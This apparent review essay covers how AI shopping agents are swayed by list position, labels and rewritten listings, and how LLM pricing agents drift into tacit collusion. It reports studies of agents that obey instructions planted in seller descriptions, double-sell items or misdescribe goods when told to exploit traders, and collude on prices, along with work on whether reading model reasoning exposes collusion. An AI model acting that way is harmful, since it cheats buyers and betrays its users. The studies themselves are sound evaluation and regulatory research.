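A shop can steer an agent by choosing which product to list first, without deceiving it. For example, a ranker orders forty pairs of headphones, the agent buys one, and the purchase becomes training data for the next ranking. Sellers also reword their listings in response to sales, which changes what the next agent reads. Researchers have measured the individual steps of this loop much better than the loop as a whole.

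### How position affects what agents buy

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements, using a mock shop called ACES. An agent sees a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and has to buy one for a typical person. The products come from real Amazon listings in eight categories, such as staplers and fitness watches. For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page by shuffling the positions, varying prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigning labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick". Because the positions were random, a preference for the top row can't reflect better products being there.

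They then fitted a conditional logit model, which gives each product a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

Vⱼ = position + labels + β₁ ln(price) + β₂ rating + β₃ ln(reviews) + θⱼ

P(choose j) = exp(Vⱼ) / Σₖ exp(Vₖ)

Here θⱼ represents whatever else makes product j attractive, such as its brand. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to a product's score. Since exp(1.224) is about 3.4, the agent is about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. If all eight products were identical, the agent would choose one from the top row about 77% of the time.

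| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-row coefficient | 1.224 | 1.045 | 0.344 |
| Choices from the top row, identical products | 77% | 74% | 59% |
| Favourite column | Second | First | Third |
| A 10% product with "Overall Pick" | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| A 10% product with "Sponsored" | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| A 10% product rated 0.1 stars higher | 15% | 20% | 16% |

The last three rows are for a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The models differ most in which column they favor. If all the products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one 37% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 11%, so no single position is best for every agent.

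These position effects are large, but differences in quality can outweigh them, so position matters most when products are similar. For Claude Sonnet 4, a rating a quarter of a star higher makes up for being in the bottom row, and for GPT-4.1 an eighth of a star is enough. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points in 14 of 17 models. The effect on GPT-4o Mini was only 20 points, but that was still more than four times the effect on people.

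Telling the agent to ignore position barely helped. In a repeat of the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4's top-row share fell from 78% to 74%. When the instructions also said the user was price-sensitive, the share fell to 65%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash began to favor the bottom row slightly. Most of the headline figures therefore describe an agent with very little information about what the user wanted. Position may matter less when the request is more specific, such as headphones under $150 by Friday.

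The bias persisted when Allouah and colleagues gave the agents a plain list of the eight products, with no page or pictures. The new checkout protocols similarly let shops send agents their catalogues as data. Claude Sonnet 4's coefficients imply that it would pick the first of eight identical products 30% of the time and the last 4%. The "Overall Pick" label had an even larger effect than before, raising a product's chance of being picked from 10% to between 56% and 73%, depending on the model.

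The bias can also change without notice to sellers or rankers tuned to it. While the paper was being written, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview made about 48% of its choices from the top row, a very slight lean toward the bottom, and the release made 64% from the top. One Fitbit watch lost 25 percentage points of market share in the switch, although nothing about the watch had changed. Between August and September 2025, the release's preference for the top row grew again, though the model's name stayed the same.

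### What one seller gains by rewriting a listing

In a second experiment, Allouah and colleagues gave one seller an AI assistant. They first ran 200 purchases in each category to measure every product's market share, then picked one product at random from those that had sold. They gave GPT-4.1 the page, the product's features and the competitors' sales, and it proposed a new title without inventing features. They then repeated the same 200 purchases with the new title.

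The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The share didn't change significantly in 18 of the 24 combinations of category and buyer, and it rose by 9 to 24 points in the other six. The new title for one desk pad was shorter, added the word "large" and moved "non-slip" and "waterproof" closer to the front. The desk pad's share rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, 5.3 with Claude Sonnet 4 and a statistically insignificant 2.0 with Gemini.

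This was a single attempt, and a seller who tried twenty titles and kept the best would presumably do better. But the assistant also knew what one particular agent had bought from every competitor, which few real sellers know.

Adding a single sentence to a product listing can also raise the price at which a model will choose the product. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, had models choose between two matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, one of which carried an added claim such as "Recommended by audio experts". They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The extra price at that point is the claim's *price-equivalent*. Six of the claims seemed equally strong when prices were equal, because models chose the product with the claim at least 95% of the time, but their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to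 21.4%. If the plain pair of headphones costs $150, the weakest of these claims supports a premium of about $2 and the strongest about $32.

Some of that premium may be reasonable, because if 100,000 people really did buy a product, their purchases are evidence about it. But one of the largest premiums in the study went to a product labeled "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over a rival labeled "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", although both labels describe the same return rate. The main reference model was GPT-4o, which is old by now, so the ranking of the claims will probably become outdated sooner than the method.

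### When many sellers rewrite at once

All of these gains went to one seller while the others made no changes. Market shares add up to 100%, so sellers can't all gain share if they all use the same assistant.

In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested what happens as more sellers rewrite their documents to be cited earlier by AI search systems. Such a system receives several documents, such as product descriptions, and writes an answer that recommends or cites some of them. The researchers rewrote documents using methods recommended in earlier work, such as adding statistics, quotations or a more authoritative tone, and measured whether the system cited them earlier. Their benchmark has over 1,900 queries on six kinds of content, from Amazon products to news.

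With GPT-4o-mini as the search system, only 3 of 54 combinations of rewriting method and content gave a statistically significant improvement. With Claude 3.5 Haiku none did, and for retail products every method moved the listing down on average. The best method for retail with GPT-4o-mini, a summary written for language models and placed at the top of the description, raised the listing 0.36 places. Putting the unedited description first in the material that the model reads raised it 2.77 places. Sellers would therefore gain more from ranking higher in the search engine that supplies this material than from rewriting their descriptions for the model.

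For the two best methods, the average gain shrank steadily as more sellers adopted them and approached zero when all did, partly because one document can only move up a list if another moves down. The test shows that the sellers' efforts cancel out, but not whether buyers get better or worse recommendations. Clearer descriptions could help an agent find the right product even if no seller gains from them.

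Later work suggests that sellers can end up worse off than if nobody had optimised their pages. *Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) measures a page's visibility by the number of words an AI answer devotes to it, with more weight for words near the beginning. Pages rewritten with any of the existing methods it tests lose visibility as more competitors optimise. At 80% adoption, pages rewritten with single-strategy methods are less visible than pages were before anyone optimised. A seller who stops rewriting at that point might do worse still, which would explain why sellers continue.

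Buecheler and colleagues describe earlier research in which sellers planted text that made search assistants promote their products and discredit rivals. Each seller had a reason to attack, but as attacks spread, the assistants recommended every product less often. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate.

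When reading claims about optimising text for AI, it is useful to ask how many others were optimising in the test. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, argues that tests with a single optimiser can't predict what happens once a technique is common. It recommends repeating each test with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of documents optimised.

### A platform and sellers that learn together

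The platform may be learning too. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates one platform and six sellers whose products differ in quality. The platform chooses how much its ranking depends on sellers' payments instead of quality, which product gets a badge, and whether to add a decoy, an inferior option that makes another product look good. Each seller chooses how much to bid for prominence and how aggressively to edit its description. The platform and sellers all use Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each action earns.

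The buyer is a formula:

U = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + B

The term B contains the biases. It adds 0.90 for a place in the top three, another 0.40 for first place and 0.15 for last place. A badge adds 1.20, a decoy 0.40 and edited text up to 1.50. A high bid brings a "Sponsored" label, which subtracts 0.35. Edited text has its full effect only in first place and about half that effect in the middle of the list. The buyer chooses by the same logit rule as in ACES. Consumer surplus is the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

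Affonso ran four conditions 100 times each, for 20,000 rounds per run.

| Condition | Platform | Sellers | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair market | Ranks by quality | No bids or editing | 0.303 | |
| Only the platform learns | Learns | No bids or editing | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Only sellers learn | Ranks by quality | Learn | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Both learn | Learns | Learn | 0.191 | −37.1% |

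When both sides learn, consumers lose more than twice the 17.4% they would lose if the two effects just added up. Affonso calls this *vertical tacit collusion*, because firms at different levels of the market harm buyers without any agreement. Unlike rival sellers who keep prices high, these firms don't have to resist undercutting one another.

The effects don't add because editing works best in first place, so its value to consumers depends on which product is ranked first. When the platform ranks by quality, the best product comes first. If all six sellers then edit as aggressively as they can, the formula predicts that the best product's share of sales will rise from 61% to 71% and consumer surplus by about 11%, close to the simulated gain. Affonso's explanation is instead that better sellers have more money to spend on editing, but editing is free in the model's payoffs. When payments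 influence the ranking, a worse product can buy first place and get the same boost. With both sides learning, the best product's share fell to 36%, and the worst product's share rose from 5.5% to 18.6%.

That mechanism is plausible, but the simulation is weaker evidence for it than the precise percentages make it seem. In a further test, Affonso fixed how much the ranking depended on payments and let only the sellers learn. Their learning raised consumer surplus by 7% to 9% when the weight on payments was 0, 0.33, 0.5 or 0.67. It lowered surplus only at a weight of 1, where the ranking ignored quality altogether, and the drop was 69.2%. A real shop that ranked products this way would probably lose customers, but the simulated buyer comes back every round.

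The loss also does not depend on sellers learning or editing. Consumers still lost 38.7% when the buyer ignored edited text, and 37.4% when sellers made the same fixed bid every time and edited nothing.

The platform's incentives are a more serious problem. The platform earns only a share of the winning seller's bid. When only the platform learns, no seller bids, so it earns nothing whatever it does and has nothing to learn from. The 27.0% loss in that condition therefore can't come from the platform discovering that exploitation is profitable, and the claim that the joint loss is more than double the sum of the separate losses relies on that number. The platform also has nothing to learn from when all sellers make the same fixed bid, because every ranking earns it the same fee.

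The simulated buyer is also easier to exploit than the agents it represents. In its formula, quality and price together separate the best and worst products by only about 0.05, while first place adds 1.30. Affonso bases the position effect on ACES but treats the 77% top-row figure as typical of all three models there, when it applies only to Claude Sonnet 4. In ACES, a rating a quarter of a star higher was enough to offset the advantage of the top row. The buyer also never adapts, whereas a real agent's developer could notice poor purchases and update the agent.

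The word "collusion" doesn't fit well either, because the sellers' own profits fell by 21.5% when both sides learned. I would conclude only that when agents favour the top of a list, whoever ranks the list largely decides whether sellers' editing promotes good products or bad ones.

### If newer agents care less about position

In Affonso's simulation, reducing bias reduces the loss that occurs when both sides learn. The loss falls from 37.1% to 24.8% when position effects are a third of their original size, to 10.9% when all the biases are reduced by three-quarters, and to zero when there is no bias.

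But these percentages compare each buyer with the same buyer in a fair market. Without its biases, the simulated buyer chooses almost at random, because quality and price barely affect its score. Its consumer surplus works out to about 0.14, lower than the 0.191 that the biased buyer gets while being exploited, because the biased buyer still benefits from whatever quality is left in the ranking. An agent that stops relying on the order of the list has to judge products well by itself, or its user may lose out.

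It is unclear whether newer agents are less biased. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that when the order was random, most of the language models it tested showed little position bias, and people showed more. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), models chose between two texts, such as product descriptions, and the share of choices that depended on the order ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, position in the search results had a modest effect on most agents, but the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third of three identical contractors 67% of the time. The order in which offers arrived had a much stronger effect, with agents favoring the first one they received.

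These studies used different tasks, so they can't establish a trend over time. They do show that position bias varies greatly between models and that a newer version of a model can have more of it, as happened with Gemini's update. If position bias fades, sellers and platforms would have reason to put more effort into badges, ratings and claims of popularity, which also strongly influence agents' choices.

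### Rankers that learn from agents' choices

In the last step of the loop, the ranker responds to what agents buy. Suppose agents would choose headphones B over headphones A 60% of the time if both were equally well placed, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The ranker gives the top spot to whichever has higher recent sales, and A happens to be ahead. If the agents have Claude Sonnet 4's preference for the top row, then in a logit model that placement multiplies A's odds by 3.4. They choose A at odds of 3.4 to 1.5, or 69% of the time. Those sales keep A on top, so the ranking is stable in the terms of performative prediction, but it is wrong because agents prefer B when placement is equal.

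With Gemini 2.5 Flash's weaker preference, as first measured, the odds of A making a sale rather than B are 1.4 to 1.5, so A gets only 48% of sales and B eventually overtakes it. A modest reduction in position bias can therefore determine whether the ranker ever corrects its mistake. The shop could also randomize the order of the two products for some visitors. Even with the stronger bias, B would get 57% of those sales, and the ranker could learn from them.

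A ranker can also correct its data for position without shuffling, but it needs an estimate of how strongly position affects the visitor's choices. A correction based on GPT-4.1, which favours the top-left corner, would be badly wrong for sales to Claude Sonnet 4. Correction would be even harder for a ranker that can't tell agents from people. The recommendations people see could then depend partly on agents' habits, through the same sharing of data that causes symbiosis bias in A/B tests.

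There is little measured evidence of how much this matters. *Behind the Prompt* (2026) provides the closest measurement. A model's AUC, a standard measure of how well it ranks relevant items above irrelevant ones, dropped by 8.5% when agents the paper classes as "low-validation" supplied half of the training data. But agents make far less than half of a shop's purchases, and the experiment did not let the retrained model shape what users saw next.

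*Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Popularity explained much of the agents' behaviour, and individual taste explained less of it than it does for people. The paper warns that unidentified agents on a platform for people could weaken personalised recommendations and make personalised rankers look worse in tests than they are. It did not measure either effect on such a platform.

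A shop that can identify some of its agents could measure their effect by training two copies of its ranker, one with the agents' purchases and one without, and comparing the lists they produce for people. If agents account for about one order in 6,000, the lists should be almost the same for now, except perhaps for products that sell so rarely that a few purchases by agents could change their rank.

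## Bargaining and pricing between automated agents

In 2011 two sellers on Amazon used software to price the same biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at about 1.2706 times the other's, and the second set its price at about 0.9983 times the first's. Each round of updates multiplied both prices by 1.2706 × 0.9983, or about 1.268. At that rate, a $50 book would pass $23 million in about 55 rounds.

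Each rule makes some sense on its own. A price just below a rival's attracts buyers who want the cheapest copy, and a seller with better reviews can charge more and still make some sales. Together, the rules form a loop like the one between the two buying services. If the first seller's multiplier had been below about 1.0017, the prices would have fallen instead. Neither program learned anything or checked whether the book was selling, so a simple price cap would have stopped the loop.

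A program that learns from its profits would soon abandon a price that nobody pays. It may instead settle on a price moderately above the competitive level, where customers still buy and nobody suspects a fault. When rival sellers all do this without any agreement, economists call it *tacit collusion*. Affonso simulated a vertical form of it.

### How algorithms learn to punish price cuts

Most research on this question uses a repeated pricing game. In each round two sellers set their prices at the same time, and each unit costs them 1 to supply. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, gives seller 1's sales as

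q₁ = 100 · exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither seller. If each seller charges whatever is best against the other's price, both end up at about 1.47, the Nash equilibrium of a single round. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92. The formula gives these profits:

| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
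|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

At 1.92, either seller can gain 7 points by cutting its price to 1.66 for one round. But if the cut leads both to charge 1.47 in the next round, the seller that cut its price earns 41 + 22 = 63 over the two rounds instead of 68. The prospect of retaliation can therefore keep both prices high, provided the sellers give enough weight to future profits.

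Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed in 2020 that Q-learning algorithms can arrive at such an arrangement without any instruction to collude. The algorithm keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every price a that it could charge after every pair of previous prices s. After each round it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ π + δ max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here π is the profit from the round, s′ is the new pair of prices, δ is the weight on future profit, and α controls how fast the entry changes. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest entry and sometimes tries a random one. Because it has separate entries for rounds that follow a rival's price cut, it can learn a specific response to cuts. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) describes a simulation in which two copies of a simple algorithm learned to answer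 a cut with a much larger one. Prices stayed high because a cut by either copy would have started a price war.

Critics doubt that pricing agents trained with Q-learning would collude in practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, note that Q-learning needs long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit it. *Artificial Collusion* argues that Q-learning agents learn to collude only over timescales irrelevant to a firm's goals, and that the experiments commit all competitors to the same algorithm.

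High prices can also result when sellers estimate demand incorrectly. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that ignore their rivals' prices. In one of their simulations, a seller's average demand is 2.5 − p + 0.4r, where p is its own price and r is the rival's. The competitive price is 1.56 and the price that maximises joint revenue is 2.08. If the two prices happen to rise and fall together, a seller that ignores its rival will estimate demand as 2.5 − 0.6p. Without making any threats, it will then choose 2.08, the same price that colluding sellers would choose.

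When sellers that ignored rivals' prices experimented only a little, prices ended near the competitive level in one simulated run, near the collusive level in another, and near neither in a third. If each seller runs enough independent experiments, prices converge to the competitive level. Sellers that take rivals' prices into account also earn more than those that don't, so Wu and Zeevi conclude that ignoring rivals is not a dependable way to collude.

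### Evidence from real markets

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues, as summarised in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), found that margins in local two-station markets rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, a single adopter would probably have gained too. But the stations chose when to adopt it, so other changes in those markets might explain part of the increase.

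Lee also cites research showing that when only some sellers have faster pricing software, prices rise for everyone. This doesn't require collusion. A slow seller gains little from a price cut if a fast rival will undercut it almost immediately, so it keeps its price high, and the fast rival can charge slightly less.

Language models are starting to set real prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions Delta Airlines, which uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, and Anthropic's Project Vend, in which Claude set prices at a small shop. These uses are too recent to have produced much public data, so the evidence on whether language models collude comes from simulated markets.

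### Language models as sellers

Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents play the pricing game for 300 rounds. Each agent received the prices from the previous 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers instructed each agent to pursue high long-run profits and did not mention collusion or retaliation. They did not give it the demand formula or tell it that its rival was also a program.

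Fish and colleagues ran the pricing game 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. In the first, they told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the second, they pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices exceeded the competitive level with both sets, and profits came close to a monopolist's with the first. They report that the results also hold with GPT-5.2, so the results don't depend on an old model.

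To find out why agents avoided cutting prices, the team reset some games to an earlier round and replaced an agent's notes with notes from other runs that warned against price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices. This is stronger evidence than the notes alone because it shows that the notes affected the prices.

The agents' observed reactions to each other's prices were mild. With the first wording, an agent's price was only about 1 cent lower when a rival's price had been 10 cents lower in the previous round. Fear of a price war may still have kept prices up, since agents that fear a price war rarely start one. Even so, these mild reactions look very different from the drastic retaliation that Q-learning produced.

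Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found a weaker effect. With the first wording, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, compared with 29% with the second. Fish and colleagues had found that agents reacted more strongly to their rivals with the first wording. Garra found stronger reactions with the second, which produced lower prices, so higher prices don't always go with stronger retaliation.

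### When sellers use different software

In most of these experiments, every seller runs the same algorithm. Keppo and colleagues used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 to test what happens when sellers differ. They call an agent patient if its instructions tell it to maximise profit over a long period, and myopic if it considers only present profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
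| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two myopic agents | About 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| One with less access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One larger and one smaller patient model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of this pattern fits the theory that the threat of retaliation sustains collusion. Future punishment doesn't deter a myopic seller, and a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't respond to them with punishment. The larger and smaller models still colluded because the smaller one followed the larger one's price.

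When a language model was paired with a Q-learning algorithm, the two failed to reach a stable high price within 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues describe this as a complete disruption of collusion and say it happens because the two algorithms cannot interpret each other's prices. Buyers still paid 8% more than in a competitive market when the Q-learner kept learning, slightly more than they paid when the sellers had unequal data.

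Lee mixed language models from different companies in a market with four sellers. The models were cheap versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek with little or no reasoning. Lee ran eleven combinations 20 times each for 200 rounds and measured collusion with the index

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05.

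| Sellers | Δ | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 |
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 |

Δ averaged 0.31 across all the mixed markets and 0.40 across markets with a single model, but the difference was not statistically significant. The market with one of each model was much less collusive than average, while combining Gemini and Claude produced the highest profits of all. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports, from a simpler experiment, that pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. Mixing brands of language model therefore does not reliably disrupt collusion,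 though mixing different types of algorithm may.

A profit index can mislead. The GPT markets scored low because prices were so high that many customers bought nothing, which is worse for buyers than a successful cartel. Something similar happened in four of the 20 runs with only Gemini. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00, and in those runs all four stayed there and earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

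Inertia seems to explain the high prices in Lee's markets better than threats do. When a rival newly undercut them after round 30, Gemini cut its price only 22% of the time and Claude only 18%. Starting from the monopoly price, a seller that dropped to 1.50 while the other three kept their prices would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 per round. DeepSeek collected part of that gain by charging a few cents less than Gemini. A seller whose software searched for profitable price cuts would probably gain much more, and the high prices might then collapse. These markets are therefore weak evidence of how long collusion would last against such a seller.

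### Whether written reasoning reveals collusion

Language models often write out their reasoning before they choose a price, so a regulator might be able to spot collusion by reading it. Lee and Park (2026) tested this in *Faithful yet Collusive* with nine models in two-seller markets and eight in three-seller markets. All sellers in a market ran the same model. They compared the influences each model described with the statistical patterns in its prices, and checked whether a model that wrote about cooperating or competing then priced accordingly.

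| Model | Δ, two sellers | Δ, three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |

How accurately a model explained its prices did not indicate whether it colluded. GPT-5 described the influences on its prices most accurately but still priced above the competitive level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 described those influences poorly but was open about cooperating. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring a model's reasoning isn't enough and that regulators should also audit prices.

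Their results are more encouraging for monitoring than that conclusion suggests. The most collusive model wrote about cooperation and priced accordingly, so a regulator who read its text could have found the collusion. However, inaccurate reasoning did not serve as a warning sign. Reading the text would have been less useful with the GPT agents in Lee's experiment, which mentioned cooperation or coordination in only 0.5% of their notes while their prices drifted above the monopoly level.

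### Bargaining in a simulated marketplace

In the pricing game, sellers can communicate only through prices. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* lets agents search, ask questions, make offers and pay. In its larger version, 100 customers' agents deal with agents for 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a place with outdoor seating, and the customer's agent has to find out which restaurants offer both and at what price. The benefit to the customer is

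Utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, so an agent that buys the wrong thing loses everything it paid. The value is twice the average price of the requested items.

When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. When the agents had to search themselves, most commercial models still did better than a rule that picks the cheapest business with the right menu and ignores the other requirements. Being able to ask questions therefore helped customers even when the search was imperfect.

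Longer lists of search results made outcomes worse. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 in the restaurant market reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses, and these were less often the right ones.

The researchers also let businesses add manipulative text to their descriptions, including invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about competitors and planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of it. With GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, planted instructions often diverted every payment to the manipulative business. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted persuasion but was sometimes vulnerable to the strongest planted instructions.

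The most consistent problem was the agents' preference for early offers. They accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality, but the ratio was 4.5 (60% to 13.3%) in the mildest case, GPT-4.1 choosing a contractor.

That ratio doesn't measure how much quality customers gave up. Taking the first proposal does no harm if all the proposals are equally good, and it seems to do little harm with three well-matched businesses, where results were near the optimum. It does more harm when a poor match replies first, which may be why longer lists led to worse results. Even when customers lose little, a business that learns from its sales would have reason to invest in faster replies before better service. The simulation didn't test this, because neither side learned from earlier transactions.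 A marketplace could reduce the advantage of speed by holding offers until a deadline and showing them together in random order.

### Promises that agents can't keep

A completed sale can still be a bad deal. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a second-hand marketplace in which 100 agents buy and sell for simulated users. They ran three markets for 30 simulated days, each with a different model. They then copied the final state of each market, handed 20 of the agents to one of five models and ran the copy for another week. The three markets, five models and three kinds of instructions gave 45 test runs.

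The marketplace doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer. Agents had instructions to list only what they owned, but each of the five models tried to promise the same item to several buyers. In one run, GPT-5.5 sold the same tablet twice.

Other agents received targets, such as three sales within five days. Attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, partly because agents agreed to more deals (1,921, up from 1,457). Attempts per 100 deals rose from about 4.9 to 5.6. A platform that reserved the item for the first buyer would prevent most of these conflicts, whatever the agents' instructions.

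The third set of instructions told agents to exploit other traders, for example by listing things they didn't own. Some models complied much more than others. The share of GPT-5.4's agreed sales in which the item was unavailable or its condition was overstated rose from 14% to 55%, while GPT-5.5's share rose only from 13% to 16%. Across all five models, agents' average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33.

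Most of that extra income disappears if buyers can check the goods. Wang and colleagues recalculated earnings assuming that any inspection before payment would reveal a missing or misdescribed item and that the buyer would refuse it. Average earnings were then $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under the instructions to exploit others. This assumes very careful buyers, but it suggests that a platform can remove much of the reward for cheating by requiring inspection before payment.

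In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents spent a week buying and selling real goods for their users, and the company examined how the choice of model affected the deals each user got. A week-long trial can't show how traders and platforms would adapt to each other over months.

### Agents that book more than they need

Agents acting for buyers could cause the opposite problem by reserving things that their users won't use. For example, a town might have 120 restaurant tables on Saturday night and 100 groups who each want one. If cancelling is free, every agent might book two tables to give its user a choice. The first 60 agents would then take all 120 tables, and the other 40 would find nothing.

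At six o'clock the 60 agents cancel their spare bookings. By then, half of the 40 unlucky groups have made other plans, and the rest take a table. Eighty groups eat out and 40 tables stay empty. If each group had made only one booking, all 100 would have eaten out. If the extra choice is worth $3 to a user and a dinner out is worth $30 to a group, the 60 users gain $180 in total from the spare bookings, while the 20 groups that miss dinner lose $600.

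No single agent can fix this by giving up its spare booking, because it would lose its own user's $3 and free just one table for a stranger. A $5 charge for late cancellations would make a spare booking cost more than it is worth for every agent at once. Restaurants might instead accept more bookings than they have tables, but each booking would then be less reliable, and agents could respond by holding even more, as the buying services did.

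### Which remedies reduce collusion

Two studies compared ways of making language-model sellers compete. Garra tested three remedies, running each seven times with the prompt wording that had produced the highest prices. The first added a warning to the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second deducted expected damages from the profits of sellers that persistently overcharged, without telling the agents how the deduction worked. The third added another seller that set random prices around the old competitive level.

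Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied two sellers who choose how much of several products to supply. The sellers can collude by dividing the market, so that each concentrates on different products. The researchers compared a written ban on collusion with a program that monitored the market and issued warnings, fines and suspensions.

| Study | Remedy | Measure of collusion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
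| Garra | Warning in the prompt | Index based on price | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Garra | Expected damages | Index based on price | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| Garra | Additional seller | Index based on price | 0.57 | −0.37 |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Written ban | Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Enforced penalties | Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 5.6% |

Instructions helped less than changes to what the sellers earned. GPT-5 Mini's average collusion score was higher with the written ban than without it. Adding a seller had the largest effect in Garra's test, but part of that effect came from ordinary competition for customers, and a regulator can't easily create a new company.

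The program that enforced penalties targeted concentration and specialisation, the same features used in the collusion score. The result therefore shows that sellers responded to the penalties, but it doesn't show that buyers paid less. The program also had to fine sellers often, issuing 427 fines over 90 runs. Both studies fixed the rules in advance, whereas real sellers' software could learn to stay just below the thresholds that trigger a fine.

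Requiring a variety of algorithms is a less dependable remedy. Differences in patience, access to data and type of algorithm each lowered prices in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, but in Lee's markets a mixture of brands could raise them. Regulators would have to know how each seller's software behaves before they could tell which mixtures lower prices. As a more practical use of their findings, Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators reviewing a merger ask whether it would give competing sellers the same pricing goals.

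### What competition law can reach

Competition law generally treats high prices as illegal collusion only when competitors have an agreement. An agreement is easiest to show when they share information or use the same service. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* reports that in March 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice told a court that hotels "cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust laws". The Justice Department's case against RealPage also targeted information sharing. Keppo and colleagues' experiment supports that approach, since prices fell when one seller had less data on its rival.

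Sellers whose programs learn separately to keep prices high have made no agreement. One proposal is to ban algorithms that threaten to punish price cuts. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues question whether such a ban would be enough. Aaron Roth, a co-author, told Quanta Magazine that "it's hard to figure out what to rule out". Wu and Zeevi's model and Lee's markets both produced high prices with little or no retaliation.

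Regulators could judge sellers by their prices instead, but they would have to estimate the competitive price from sales and costs, whereas researchers running an experiment can calculate it because they wrote the demand formula. A high price may also reflect a shortage or a better product. Lee's results make it harder to decide whom to blame, because the model that raised prices the most earned less than the models that followed it.

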